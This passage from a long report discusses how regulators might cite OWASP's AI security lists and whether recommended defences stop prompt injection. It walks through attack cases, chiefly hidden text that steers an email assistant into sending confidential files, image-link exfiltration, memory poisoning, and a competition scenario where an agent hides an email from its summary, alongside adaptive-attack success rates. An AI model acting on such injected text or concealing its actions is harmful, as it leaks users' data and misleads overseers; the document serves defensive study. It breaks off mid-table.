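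The repaired law then drew the opposite complaint. Sherri Connelly, whose impairment a physician had rated at 5%, argued that the named edition would not be updated and might become obsolete. McCullough (2026), in *Sherri M. Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, rejected the argument in August 2026, as the same court had in dozens of earlier cases. By then the named printing was seventeen years old. Pennsylvania's courts will evidently not strike down a fixed-edition reference because of its age, so pressure to update one has to come from the legislature or the people affected.

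### When courts accept later editions

There is a respectable case for the clause struck down in Pennsylvania. Baer (2017), dissenting in *Protz, M. v. WCAB (Derry SD)*, argued that the legislature had already made the important choice, which was to have qualified physicians use up-to-date medical knowledge. Freezing the method, he wrote, "hinders the accuracy of claimant impairment ratings". He relied on a 1996 ruling in which New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a similar clause about the same handbook. That court thought it impractical to expect legislators to write medical standards themselves, and saw periodic revision as normal in a fast-changing speciality. AI security changes at least as fast, so Baer's argument has some force there too.

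But the dissent does not explain what would happen if a new edition were bad. The majority's supporters wanted someone in government to be able to block such an edition. In a short concurrence in *Mary Ann Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (Derry Area School District)*, Chief Justice Thomas Saylor agreed with the result "at least in the absence of some sort of ongoing legislative or administrative review".

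Cohn Jubelirer compares two other Pennsylvania cases that show what such a review involves. In 2018 the Commonwealth Court struck down part of a law on fireworks sales because it adopted a private safety code "or any subsequent edition" and put no limits on future editions. In 2010 the same court had upheld a law that adopted future editions of a private building code. The legislature had set up an advisory council of people from the construction industry to check each revision against criteria in the statute. If the council found a change inappropriate, the state's labour department had to leave it out.

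The US Supreme Court seems to look for something similar. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a federal agency to rely on a private company to run a telephone subsidy fund, in part because the company only advised and the agency kept the final decision. The Court has not struck down a statute for improper delegation since 1935, whereas Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did so in 2016 and 2017. But Wecht and McIntyre attribute this contrast to coincidence and think the two courts' doctrines differ only at the margins.

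OWASP's process is in some ways more open than the one the Pennsylvania court faulted in *Protz*, because anyone may take part. A defender of a latest-edition reference could fairly say that a company worried about the next list should help write it. But OWASP's volunteers have no duty to give reasoned answers to a company's objections, and no court reviews the ranking. US federal policy favours outside standards whose authors meet tests of openness, balance, due process and appeal. OWASP does well on openness but has no rule to ensure balance.

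A legislature could not easily fix this by giving OWASP instructions. Wecht and McIntyre doubt that a state can constitutionally tell a private organisation what to publish. They also point out that 44 states use or recommend the AMA's Guides, so the AMA is unlikely to take orders from one of them. OWASP, which writes for readers worldwide, would have even less reason to. The government therefore has to provide the safeguard itself, as it did with the building code, through an official body that reads the new edition and can reject it.

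### Ohio's year to conform

Ohio's safe harbour gives a company a defence against lawsuits after a data breach if it reasonably conforms to the "current version" of a listed framework, but allows time to adopt revisions. Under *Section 1354.03* of the Ohio Revised Code, a company that conforms to a framework has one year from the publication date stated in a final revision to conform to that revision. If it relies on a combination of frameworks and two or more change, the year runs from the latest publication date. A company whose two frameworks changed in January and October would have until the following October to conform to both.

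Ohio's law still refers to the latest edition, and legislators do not vote on each revision. But they have a year to amend the law if they dislike a revision, and companies have a year to budget, retrain staff and change their systems. The consequences are also milder than they were for Protz, because a company that ignores the revision breaks no rule and loses only a legal defence it may never need.

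A grace period works less well if different authorities handle the same revision differently. Ohio lists the current version of NIST SP 800-171, while the US defence department has held its contractors to an older revision, so a defence contractor in Ohio may have to track both. A grace period also works less well for a document that changes often. If OWASP's volunteers published a new list every year, a company with a year to conform could always be one edition behind.

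### Dated standards in the EU

The European Commission cites harmonised standards in the Official Journal by number and year. If CEN and CENELEC revise a standard, the new version gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. The Commission can keep the old citation for a transition period, during which manufacturers may use either version, and then withdraw it. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard they think falls short of the law, and the Commission can refuse to cite it or cite it with restrictions.

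The effect is close to that of a US fixed-edition reference, except that the Commission only has to change a citation, not the underlying legislation. If it cites prEN 18282, the AI Act's security standard, the committee's later revisions will need a new citation. This causes a delay, but it means a public authority looks at the text before companies gain legal protection from it.

### Who may read and copy the text

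When a law cites an outside document, people may also have to pay a private publisher to read a rule that applies to them. Bremer, in *Incorporation by reference in an open-government age*, therefore calls access to the law the greatest challenge of incorporation by reference. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for writing the standards.

Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit that puts legal texts online, has gone to court in both the US and Europe over public access to standards used in law. In Europe, it and an Irish group asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled against the Commission, reasoning that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was therefore an overriding public interest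 in letting people see them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) extended the principle in April 2026, in a case about cigarettes. EU law limits the tar and nicotine that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them using methods in ISO standards. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking wanted the national regulator to check whether filter cigarettes met the limits. According to *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, a summary by the software vendor IBF Solutions, the judges held that the public must have free access to the ISO standards and that the EU must bear the cost.

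Neither ruling abolished copyright in standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the second and stressed that the court "does not pronounce itself on the existence or not of copyright". ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission, challenged wider access by suing the European Commission in December 2024. According to the notice of *Case T-631/24* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), they complained that the European Commission had failed to consult them and had not considered international standards separately from harmonised ones.

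In the United States, the standards body ASTM and two others sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. A federal appeals court ruled in September 2023 that posting them noncommercially was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright on becoming law. The edition also mattered. A trial judge had earlier found no fair use for 32 standards because the posted text differed in substance from the incorporated text.

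OWASP's lists avoid most of this dispute. OWASP publishes the LLM Top 10 under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 4.0) that lets anyone copy, share and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit the source and release any adaptation on the same terms. A regulator could print the whole list as an annex to its rule and keep it there after OWASP published a new edition. This would help companies bound by a fixed edition, which need access to the old text for as long as it applies. ACUS advises agencies to consider availability when they choose between standards, and OWASP's lists are more readily available than standards that are sold.

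The condition on adaptations could still inconvenience a standards body that wanted to rework the list and sell the result. The AI Exchange has no such condition.

### A rule that cites the 2025 list when the 2026 edition appears

Suppose a regulator required companies to mitigate the risks in the LLM Top 10 while the 2025 edition was current. The company with the email assistant passed an audit against that edition last month, and OWASP published the 2026 edition this morning. Whether the company must now meet the new edition depends on how the regulator worded the citation.

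| Wording of the rule | Duty this morning | What must happen before the 2026 text binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| "The 2025 edition" | 2025 text | The regulator amends the rule |
| "The latest edition" | 2026 text | Nothing |
| "The latest edition, with one year to conform" | 2025 text is still enough | A year passes |
| "The edition cited in the regulator's current notice" | 2025 text | The regulator issues a new notice |
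| "Good industry practice" | Uncertain | A regulator or court accepts the 2026 text as good practice |

If the rule refers to the latest edition, last month's audit report may already describe the wrong duty. Excessive agency has risen from sixth place to third. This makes no difference if the company must deal with all ten risks, but if the rule allowed it to start with the top five, the assistant's power to send messages would have become a priority as soon as the new edition came out. In a state with Pennsylvania's case law, the company's lawyers could also challenge the whole rule, as Protz's did.

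Under the fixed-edition wording, a new edition does not change what the company is required to do. But if its engineers prefer the 2026 edition and follow it alone, the company could be in breach over anything that appears only in the old one. A published equivalency policy of the kind ACUS recommends would solve this, provided someone at the regulator had time to compare the two editions.

If a law gives companies a year to conform to a revised list, it should be clear when that year starts. OWASP announced its "2025" list in November 2024, so a year counted from publication would have ended in November 2025, but a company going by the title might have thought it had until the end of 2026. Ohio's drafters avoided this confusion by counting from the publication date stated in the revision.

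If a rule requires only good practice, a new edition can be used as evidence against a company as soon as it is published. This hardly matters for prompt injection, which OWASP has warned about in every edition. For an unfamiliar risk, a court would have to decide how soon a reasonable company would read and act on a new list, and courts might well disagree.

A notice that the regulator can reissue seems the best of the five options for a list like this one. A public official decides whether changes the volunteers vote for become binding on companies, and the notice can set a transition period. When reissuing it, the regulator can also restate each risk as a measure that a company can take and an auditor can check. This option depends on the regulator having staff who will read each new edition promptly. Without them, the notice would become outdated just as a fixed-edition reference does.

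## What the lists say about prompt injection and agent attacks

A regulator that wanted to turn OWASP's risks into auditable measures would have to start from the text under each heading. Some of that text could go into a rule almost unchanged, such as the advice to keep passwords out of a model's system prompt. Other passages state aims that no test can confirm, such as resisting manipulation.

The table shows the 2026 LLM Top 10, in the order SC Media reported, beside the Agentic Top 10, as the AI testing company Giskard (2025) lists it. Entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

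| Rank | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack (an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do) |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain (tampered models, data or components) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
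| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures (one agent's error spreads to others) |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search that finds documents for a model) | Human-agent trust exploitation (a person acts on an agent's false output) |
| 10 | Improper output handling (other software trusts what the model produces) | Rogue agents |

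The volunteers consider the lists complementary and neither of them complete, according to Invicti.

### From resisting manipulation to containing it

The 2026 entry on prompt injection is broad enough to cover the stranger's white-on-white paragraph. Respan (2026), a company that sells attack tests for AI agents, explains in its guide to the list that the hostile text need not come from the user, be visible on the screen or be readable by a person. The text can be in an image, an audio track, a tool's output or the model's memory of an earlier session.

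In one of the volunteers' new examples, an attacker writes hostile text in a place that a company trusts but almost anyone can post to, such as a support ticket or a feedback form. When an employee's model reads the text, it acts with the employee's access and can copy out a database that the attacker could never have opened. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes this example as part of a large addition on agents.

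Database programmers solved a similar problem long ago with the parameterised query, which marks input such as a customer's name as data so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to mark the text they read, such as a newsletter, as data. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo concluded in a ReversingLabs article that every countermeasure "lowers probability without reaching zero".

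OWASP's volunteers advise developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti quotes blunter advice from the list: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said in OWASP's press release that security must put "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do".

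The 2026 edition largely returns to the priorities of 2023, with more insistence. In the 2023 edition, the volunteers already wrote that no foolproof prevention existed inside the model. Their first two countermeasures were to restrict the model's access to other systems and to have a person approve sensitive actions. The 2025 edition instead began with constraining the model's behaviour through the system prompt, according to *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, notes on the list by the security blogger chipkkang9. Checks on the form of the output came second, filters third and restricting access fourth. The order matters to a busy developer, who might have read the top of the 2025 entry and written a stricter system prompt, but would now look at the sending tool first.

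A small program between the model and its tools could contain the email assistant. OWASP advises developers to route privileged actions through what Respan calls a "deterministic policy engine", which is ordinary code that checks each action against fixed rules just before it runs. One rule might be that no file leaves the company until the employee confirms it. The hidden paragraph could still fool the model into finding the merger files and trying to send them, but the program would block the attempt.

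Containment is also much easier to test. To test whether the model resists injection, a tester has to invent hostile messages, and a hundred failed attempts don't show that the next wording will fail. She can test the rule about company files by bypassing the model and sending the forbidden request to the program herself. This simulates a fully compromised model, so she doesn't need to find a message that would compromise it.

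The rule would not prevent every leak. The hidden paragraph might contain an instruction to add an image to the summary, with a passage from the merger file in the image's web address. When the employee opens the summary, the mail program fetches the image, which sends the passage to the attacker's server. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition covers this attack under improper output handling, ranked tenth. A company that addressed only the top three risks could still leak the file this way, even if it had restricted the sending tool.

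### Excessive agency and hidden context

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, which an email assistant could illustrate. The assistant has excessive functionality if it only needs to read a mailbox but its tool can also send from it. It has excessive permissions if it logs in with an account that can delete records when it only needs to look them up. It has excessive autonomy if it takes a serious action without anyone confirming it. OWASP therefore advises giving the model fewer tools, tools that do less, and narrower permissions.

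A tester can check most of this by listing the tools, reading the account's permissions and trying to trigger an action without confirmation. It is harder to decide how much access and autonomy the task needs. The employee asked the assistant to answer routine mail, so it must be able to send replies. One tester might accept a tool that replies only to the original sender, though in this attack the sender is the attacker. Another might require a person to approve every reply.

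Human approval also has weaknesses that a yes-or-no check would miss. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that show a harmless label such as "Update customer record" while the underlying action directly changes a production database. It also warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. A tester who records only that the assistant has an approval step does not know whether an employee with forty messages to clear would notice the merger files.

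Hidden context exposure replaces the 2025 entry on system prompt leaks. The volunteers widened it to cover anything the developer gives the model but does not show the user, including tool descriptions and passages of company policy. This material can help an attacker a lot. If the stranger knew that the assistant had a tool called "send message" and what details it required, they could make the hidden paragraph far more precise.

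OWASP advises developers to assume that users will discover the hidden context. Developers should keep passwords and access tokens out of it and should not rely on it alone to control who may do what, SC Media reports. This is probably the most checkable advice discussed here. A tester with access to the full text the model receives can search it for secrets. She can then use an account without the required permission to request something the instructions forbid, and see whether anything besides the model blocks the request. She does not need to prove that the instructions are impossible to extract, because the design no longer depends on keeping them secret.

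### Tools, memory and messages between agents

A system has excessive agency whenever it has more power than it needs, even before any attack. Tool misuse, second in the Agentic Top 10, can happen even when an agent needs all the power it has. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures sorted by OWASP's categories, counts a failure as tool misuse when the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely "while remaining within its granted privileges". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents out of the company.

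OWASP's general remedy is "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. But safe tools can be dangerous in combination. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer catalogue of threats that accompanies the list, warns that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways and get past the limits on each one. The theft involves searching the company's files and then replying to a customer, each of which is harmless alone. A tester could work through the six ordered pairs of the assistant's three tools in an afternoon, but an agent with twenty tools has 380 pairs, before counting longer chains.

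The same catalogue recommends checking that the user has permission for each action the agent is about to take. This works well against an employee who asks the assistant to open files she isn't allowed to read. It would not have stopped the stranger, because the assistant was using the account of an employee who was allowed to read the merger files. To block the attack, the system would also have to track where the request came from.

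Memory poisoning makes one successful injection last. Suppose the assistant keeps notes between sessions, and the hidden paragraph contains an instruction to remember that the finance team wants copies of all contracts sent to a certain address. The employee deletes the newsletter, but the note remains, and the assistant may act on it weeks later. OWASP advises developers to check what goes into memory, keep different users' memories apart, record where each item came from and let unverified items expire. A tester can verify the separation and the expiry dates. Checking a note's content raises the original problem again, because a false note can look just like a true one.

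The test also needs a different design. An ordinary injection test plants a hostile message, gives the agent one task and records what happens, so an agent could pass and still have stored the instruction for later. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of injection through agents' memory, criticises the Agentic Top 10 for naming persistent memory poisoning without offering a method for evaluating it across sessions. It makes the same criticism of AgentDojo, a widely used test with 629 security cases, so the gap is not unique to OWASP. A company could reasonably report that it had tested for "memory and context poisoning" even if its test could not detect poisoning that takes effect later.

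The entry on communication between agents is easier to turn into requirements because it uses familiar techniques. If the company splits its assistant into one agent that reads mail and another that searches files, OWASP recommends that they prove their identities to each other, encrypt and sign their messages, and reject old messages that are resent. A tester can alter a message in transit and see whether the second agent rejects it.

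But a signature only shows who sent a message, not whether the sender has been manipulated. The mail agent could act on the hidden paragraph and send the file agent a correctly signed request for the merger documents. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), which traces attacks back to the point where hostile data entered a system, similarly places the protocol between agents outside the individual application and attributes the rest of the risk to indirect prompt injection and to poisoned memory or context. A perfect score on signatures and encryption therefore covers only part of the risk under this heading.

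When it launched the Agentic Top 10, OWASP (2025) announced an "Agentic Adoption Challenge" that would offer organisations "recognition, certification" for putting the list into practice. A certifier could easily check whether messages are signed, but would first have to decide how much protection against goal hijack or memory poisoning is enough.

### The email assistant in five texts

A company's duties would depend heavily on which OWASP list a regulator cited.

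| Text | Where the hidden paragraph falls | Where the power to send falls | Advice most relevant to the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10, 2023 | Prompt injection (1st) | Excessive agency (8th) | Use a read-only mail tool, or have a person send each message |
| LLM Top 10, 2025 | Prompt injection (1st) | Excessive agency (6th) | The same |
| LLM Top 10, 2026 | Prompt injection (1st) | Excessive agency (3rd) | Check every privileged action in ordinary code before it runs |
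| Agentic Top 10 | Agent goal hijack (1st) | Tool misuse (2nd) | Give the agent the least autonomy that the task allows |
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Input manipulation (1st), at a stretch | No entry | Train the model on hostile inputs and check what comes in |

The volunteers foresaw this attack in 2023. The eighth entry of that year's list, on excessive agency, describes an assistant that summarises a user's mail through a tool that can also send messages, and an incoming email that tricks it into sending spam. In the 2025 edition, the email instead tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Both editions offer the same remedies. A company that had followed the 2023 entry could have kept its merger files private, but because its assistant has to answer mail, it would have needed the remedy that requires a person to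 press "send".

The advice on this attack therefore changed less than its rank did. NTTデータ先端技術 notes that the entry on excessive agency gained little new text in 2026, and takes its rise in rank as a sign that long-predicted dangers had begun to occur in practice.

The Agentic Top 10 divides the same attack differently. The hidden paragraph is a goal hijack, because it replaces the employee's aim with the stranger's, and the outgoing message is tool misuse. Both entries are at the top of the list. If the hidden paragraph also left a note in the agent's memory, the sixth entry would apply too. The older LLM lists have no such entry. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, matched its own attack categories to the 2025 edition and found no dedicated category for agent memory or communication between agents. It therefore filed attacks through several agents under prompt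 injection and excessive agency.

The draft Machine Learning Security Top 10 would help least. It was written for classifiers, such as programs that label photographs or flag suspicious network traffic. Its first entry, input manipulation, covers inputs altered to mislead a model, which arguably include the newsletter. But a classifier has no tools, so the list doesn't cover taking away the assistant's power to send. A company could act on all ten entries and leave the assistant as dangerous as before. A regulator who picked this list because "machine learning" sounded like the broader term would have missed the attack.

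### Prompt injection and Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers cybersecurity for high-risk systems, so a language model that ranks job applicants is a better example than the office assistant. An applicant might add a line of white text to her CV instructing the model to rank her first. Would a developer who had done nothing about this be in breach?

The paragraph begins with a general duty for high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It next requires measures suited to the circumstances and the risks. It then names particular attacks: data poisoning, which corrupts the training data; model poisoning, which corrupts ready-made components used in training; inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"); confidentiality attacks; and model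 flaws. It does not mention prompt injection.

There is a good case that the Act covers the CV anyway. The applicant is an outsider who alters the system's output by exploiting a weakness, which is what the general duty describes. Her white text is also, in the ordinary sense of the words, an input designed to make the model err, since the employer wanted the best candidate first and got someone else. The drafters wrote that the measures "shall include, where appropriate" those against the named attacks, and "include" suggests that the list is not exhaustive. It would also be odd for a law on AI security to omit the risk that practitioners have ranked first in every edition of the LLM Top 10.

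The case against depends on what the technical terms mean. An adversarial example usually means an input with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer, such as a few altered pixels that make it label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The model that obeys the CV processes the text correctly but follows an instruction from the wrong person. Security specialists distinguish the two. OWASP's AI Exchange lists evasion and prompt injection as separate threats. Sotiropoulos, in slides for NIST, put evasion and data poisoning under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI.

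A developer facing a fine could also cite the drafting history to argue that legislators had the chance to name prompt injection and chose not to. The term did not exist when the European Commission proposed the paragraph in 2021, which could explain why the draft left it out, but the legislators later reopened the list and added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. By the time they adopted the Act in 2024, OWASP had already ranked prompt injection first.

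The general duty seems to be enough for a court to find that a system any applicant can reprogram is not resilient, whether or not the CV counts as an adversarial example. The classification would still affect what the developer has to do, because the Act calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attacks it names. If injection falls only under the general duty, the developer can more easily argue that limiting the damage was enough.

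The injection against the office assistant ends in a leak, so the text might also cover it as a confidentiality attack. In machine learning, though, that phrase usually refers to extracting a model's training data or its internal workings, and the leaked merger files were neither.

The draft standard prEN 18282 partly resolves this. It briefly covers prompt injection, although CEN/CENELEC's summary of the draft does not mention it and repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word. The committee that turned Article 15 into technical detail evidently thought that injection belonged there. This supports the wider reading, but the committee's view does not bind a court.

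The committee also promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The top-ten lists lack such criteria. They are easier to write for corrupted training data, where a developer can record the source of each file, than for prompt injection, where the attacker can use any words. Even if the standard eventually gives a presumption of conformity, a developer who had followed the brief passage on injection might still have to argue about whether it covered enough.

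### Studies of what the frameworks cover

Several groups of researchers have tried to quantify the gaps. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) examined three documents that organisations use to govern AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI drawn up for the European Commission. Five researchers reviewed the documents line by line, and four industry experts checked their work. They recorded 136 security concerns and scored them for severity, openness to attack, distance between compliance and security, and underlying cause.

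People quote the finding that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, which the laboratory's summary of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* reports. That percentage must describe a smaller group than all 136 concerns, because 94 of 136 would be 69.12% and 95 would be 69.85%. The researchers also found their concerns by reading the documents, not by attacking systems that followed them. None of the three documents is mainly a security standard, so gaps are unsurprising. The study's better point is that many organisations treat such documents as security guides and assume that compliance protects them, which *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* calls "a premise that has not been fully tested".

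Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen frameworks on threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3%. They had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 candidate threats, which a certified specialist reviewed. They then organised the risks into 193 items in nine categories and scored each framework on every item using a three-point scale.

OWASP's 65.3% is probably an average mark of 1.96 out of 3, rather than the share of threats it covers. The published averages go as low as 1.231, which suggests marks from 1 to 3. The researchers also found that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which could not be true if OWASP covered two-thirds of the threats. On a scale of 1 to 3, a framework that covered nothing would score 33.3%. If the lowest mark counted as 0% instead, OWASP would score about 48%. It would still be the best of the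 sixteen, but its average would fall just short of the minimum of 2 that the researchers had set.

A checklist's coverage percentage depends on how finely researchers divide the threats, so it means little to a regulator who doesn't know how they did so. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* starts from the Agentic Top 10 and reduces everything specific to agents to two classes of attack, indirect injection and poisoned memory or context. It treats the rest as ordinary software problems, such as tampered components, or as problems outside the application, such as a dishonest employee. Nguyen and colleagues count 193 threats in much the same area. Both approaches can be sensible, because the first group wanted to trace attacks through a program and the second wanted a detailed survey. But a checklist that covers both classes in the first study would score 100% there and could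 still miss half of the 193 threats in the second.

Broad headings also raise the score. *The Agent Incident Registry* assigned at least one Agentic Top 10 category to all 451 records it considered within the list's scope. This shows that the ten headings work well as an index, which is how the registry uses them, but not that a company following the list would have avoided the 451 failures. The heading "Rogue agents", for instance, covers any agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function, and most serious failures could fit that description.

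Researchers who build test attacks have been more careful than most vendors about claiming coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compared its ACE attack set with 25 OWASP categories, ten from the 2025 LLM list and fifteen from the longer catalogue of agent threats. Eleven categories had at least one matching attack, three had a partial match and eleven had none. The study describes a match as "a claim about presence rather than exhaustive coverage". One attack that hides text in a web page is enough to mark prompt injection as represented, even if the set contains no attack through images or memory.

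OWASP's own mapping is by far the largest. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 outside frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act. OWASP offers it as a way to find which controls address which risks and to "assess coverage gaps". This could save weeks of work for a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001. Where the crosswalk lists no control from that standard for a vulnerability, the company may need a measure the standard does not require.

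A filled cell is harder to interpret, because a control can be related to a risk without preventing it. Suppose a mapping pairs excessive agency with a control that requires a company to review access rights every year. At its review, the company with the email assistant confirms that the assistant's account has the access its owner approved, and marks the control as met. Its compliance software then shows excessive agency as covered. The assistant can still send the merger files to a stranger, because nobody in the review asked whether it should be able to, and the mapping didn't require anyone to test whether it could.

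## Whether the recommended countermeasures stop attacks in experiments

Researchers test a countermeasure by attacking a system that uses it and measuring the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

To keep a model from obeying an attacker, OWASP's lists recommend filtering inputs, training the model to resist, and separating trusted from untrusted text. Least privilege (giving the system only the access it needs) and human approval instead limit the damage if the model obeys anyway. Researchers have tested filtering, training and text separation much more often than least privilege or human approval, and the results are discouraging.

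### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their inventors' own tests. Those tests often replayed a fixed set of known attack messages, whereas this study used *adaptive* attackers, who change their messages based on how the system responds. In the automated attacks, a program proposes messages, scores the system's response to each one and revises the most promising. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online competition.

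Ten of the twelve defences deal mainly with prompt injection.

| Countermeasure | Defence | Result of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Separating text | Spotlighting (markers set trusted text apart) | Above 95% success |
| Separating text | Prompt Sandwiching (the user's request appears again after the untrusted text) | Above 95% |
| Training | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
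| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel (a secret test task) | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON (a second run with a dummy request) | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

On a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate was as low as 1% against the two separating defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other two of the twelve defences, which target jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get forbidden material out of the model), did no better.

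The filters failed partly because many of the successful messages did not look hostile. A filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a good deal of harmless text. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Training failed because the models had learned to resist the kinds of attack in their training examples, and the attackers found other kinds. More examples may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents trained on more injection attacks became easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

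These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The stranger with the newsletter would have neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Why a good score on a fixed test can mislead

Suppose a vendor tests a filter for the email assistant on 1,000 known attack messages, and it stops 990. The vendor correctly reports an attack success rate of 1%, but this is an average over messages the vendor chose. An attacker can choose which message to send. Once he finds one of the ten that get through, he can use it every time, and his success rate may be close to 100%.

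*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much more often injections succeed when the attacker can retry and revise them, using 1,024 tasks for agents that browse the web. The original injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on about 5 tasks, or 0.49%. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the message after each failure, it succeeded on about 668, or 65.23%. Most of the increase came from revising the message, since 64 independent attempts with a 0.49% chance each would succeed at least once on only about 27% of tasks. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 resisted best, with attacks succeeding on 30.66% of tasks. Against the other five models, they succeeded on 79% to 95%.

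Results also depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 500-round attacks against systems where the attacker types directly to the model. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, so they would have passed a 200-round test.

Whether a countermeasure stops attacks in an experiment depends partly on the attacker's skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a group of AI agents shared notes while searching for attack messages that worked. Every target model became markedly less resistant as the attacking models became more capable. Most researchers keep their attack programs private to prevent misuse, and the only reproducible open-source one, Siren, had a very low success rate even against the previous generation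 of models. A company that tested its assistant with Siren would probably be reassured but learn little about how well the assistant resists a skilled attacker.

### Two public competitions

Competitions give attackers time and a reason to be inventive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to violate their policies more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

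Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct injection. When the attack sought a forbidden action rather than a forbidden answer, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A company that tests its assistant only by typing hostile requests into it therefore tests only the route on which attackers succeeded least often.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. Bigger and more capable models were not consistently safer, so a company could not expect the next release to solve the problem.

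In a later Gray Swan competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, very close to the email assistant's case, a fake marketing email gets the agent to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary.

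The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose in proportion to attempts throughout, so the attackers were not running out of ideas. They could read the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

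### Success rates for current models

Models have since become much better at resisting known attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the model outperformed its competitors on a Gray Swan test in late 2025. Strong attacks against it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

In September 2026, Anthropic published newer figures in the system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks from its competitions across 37 scenarios. For coding tasks, Anthropic also used an adaptive attacker called Shade, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Some of Shade's runs included *probes*, which inspect incoming material for signs of an injection.

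| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
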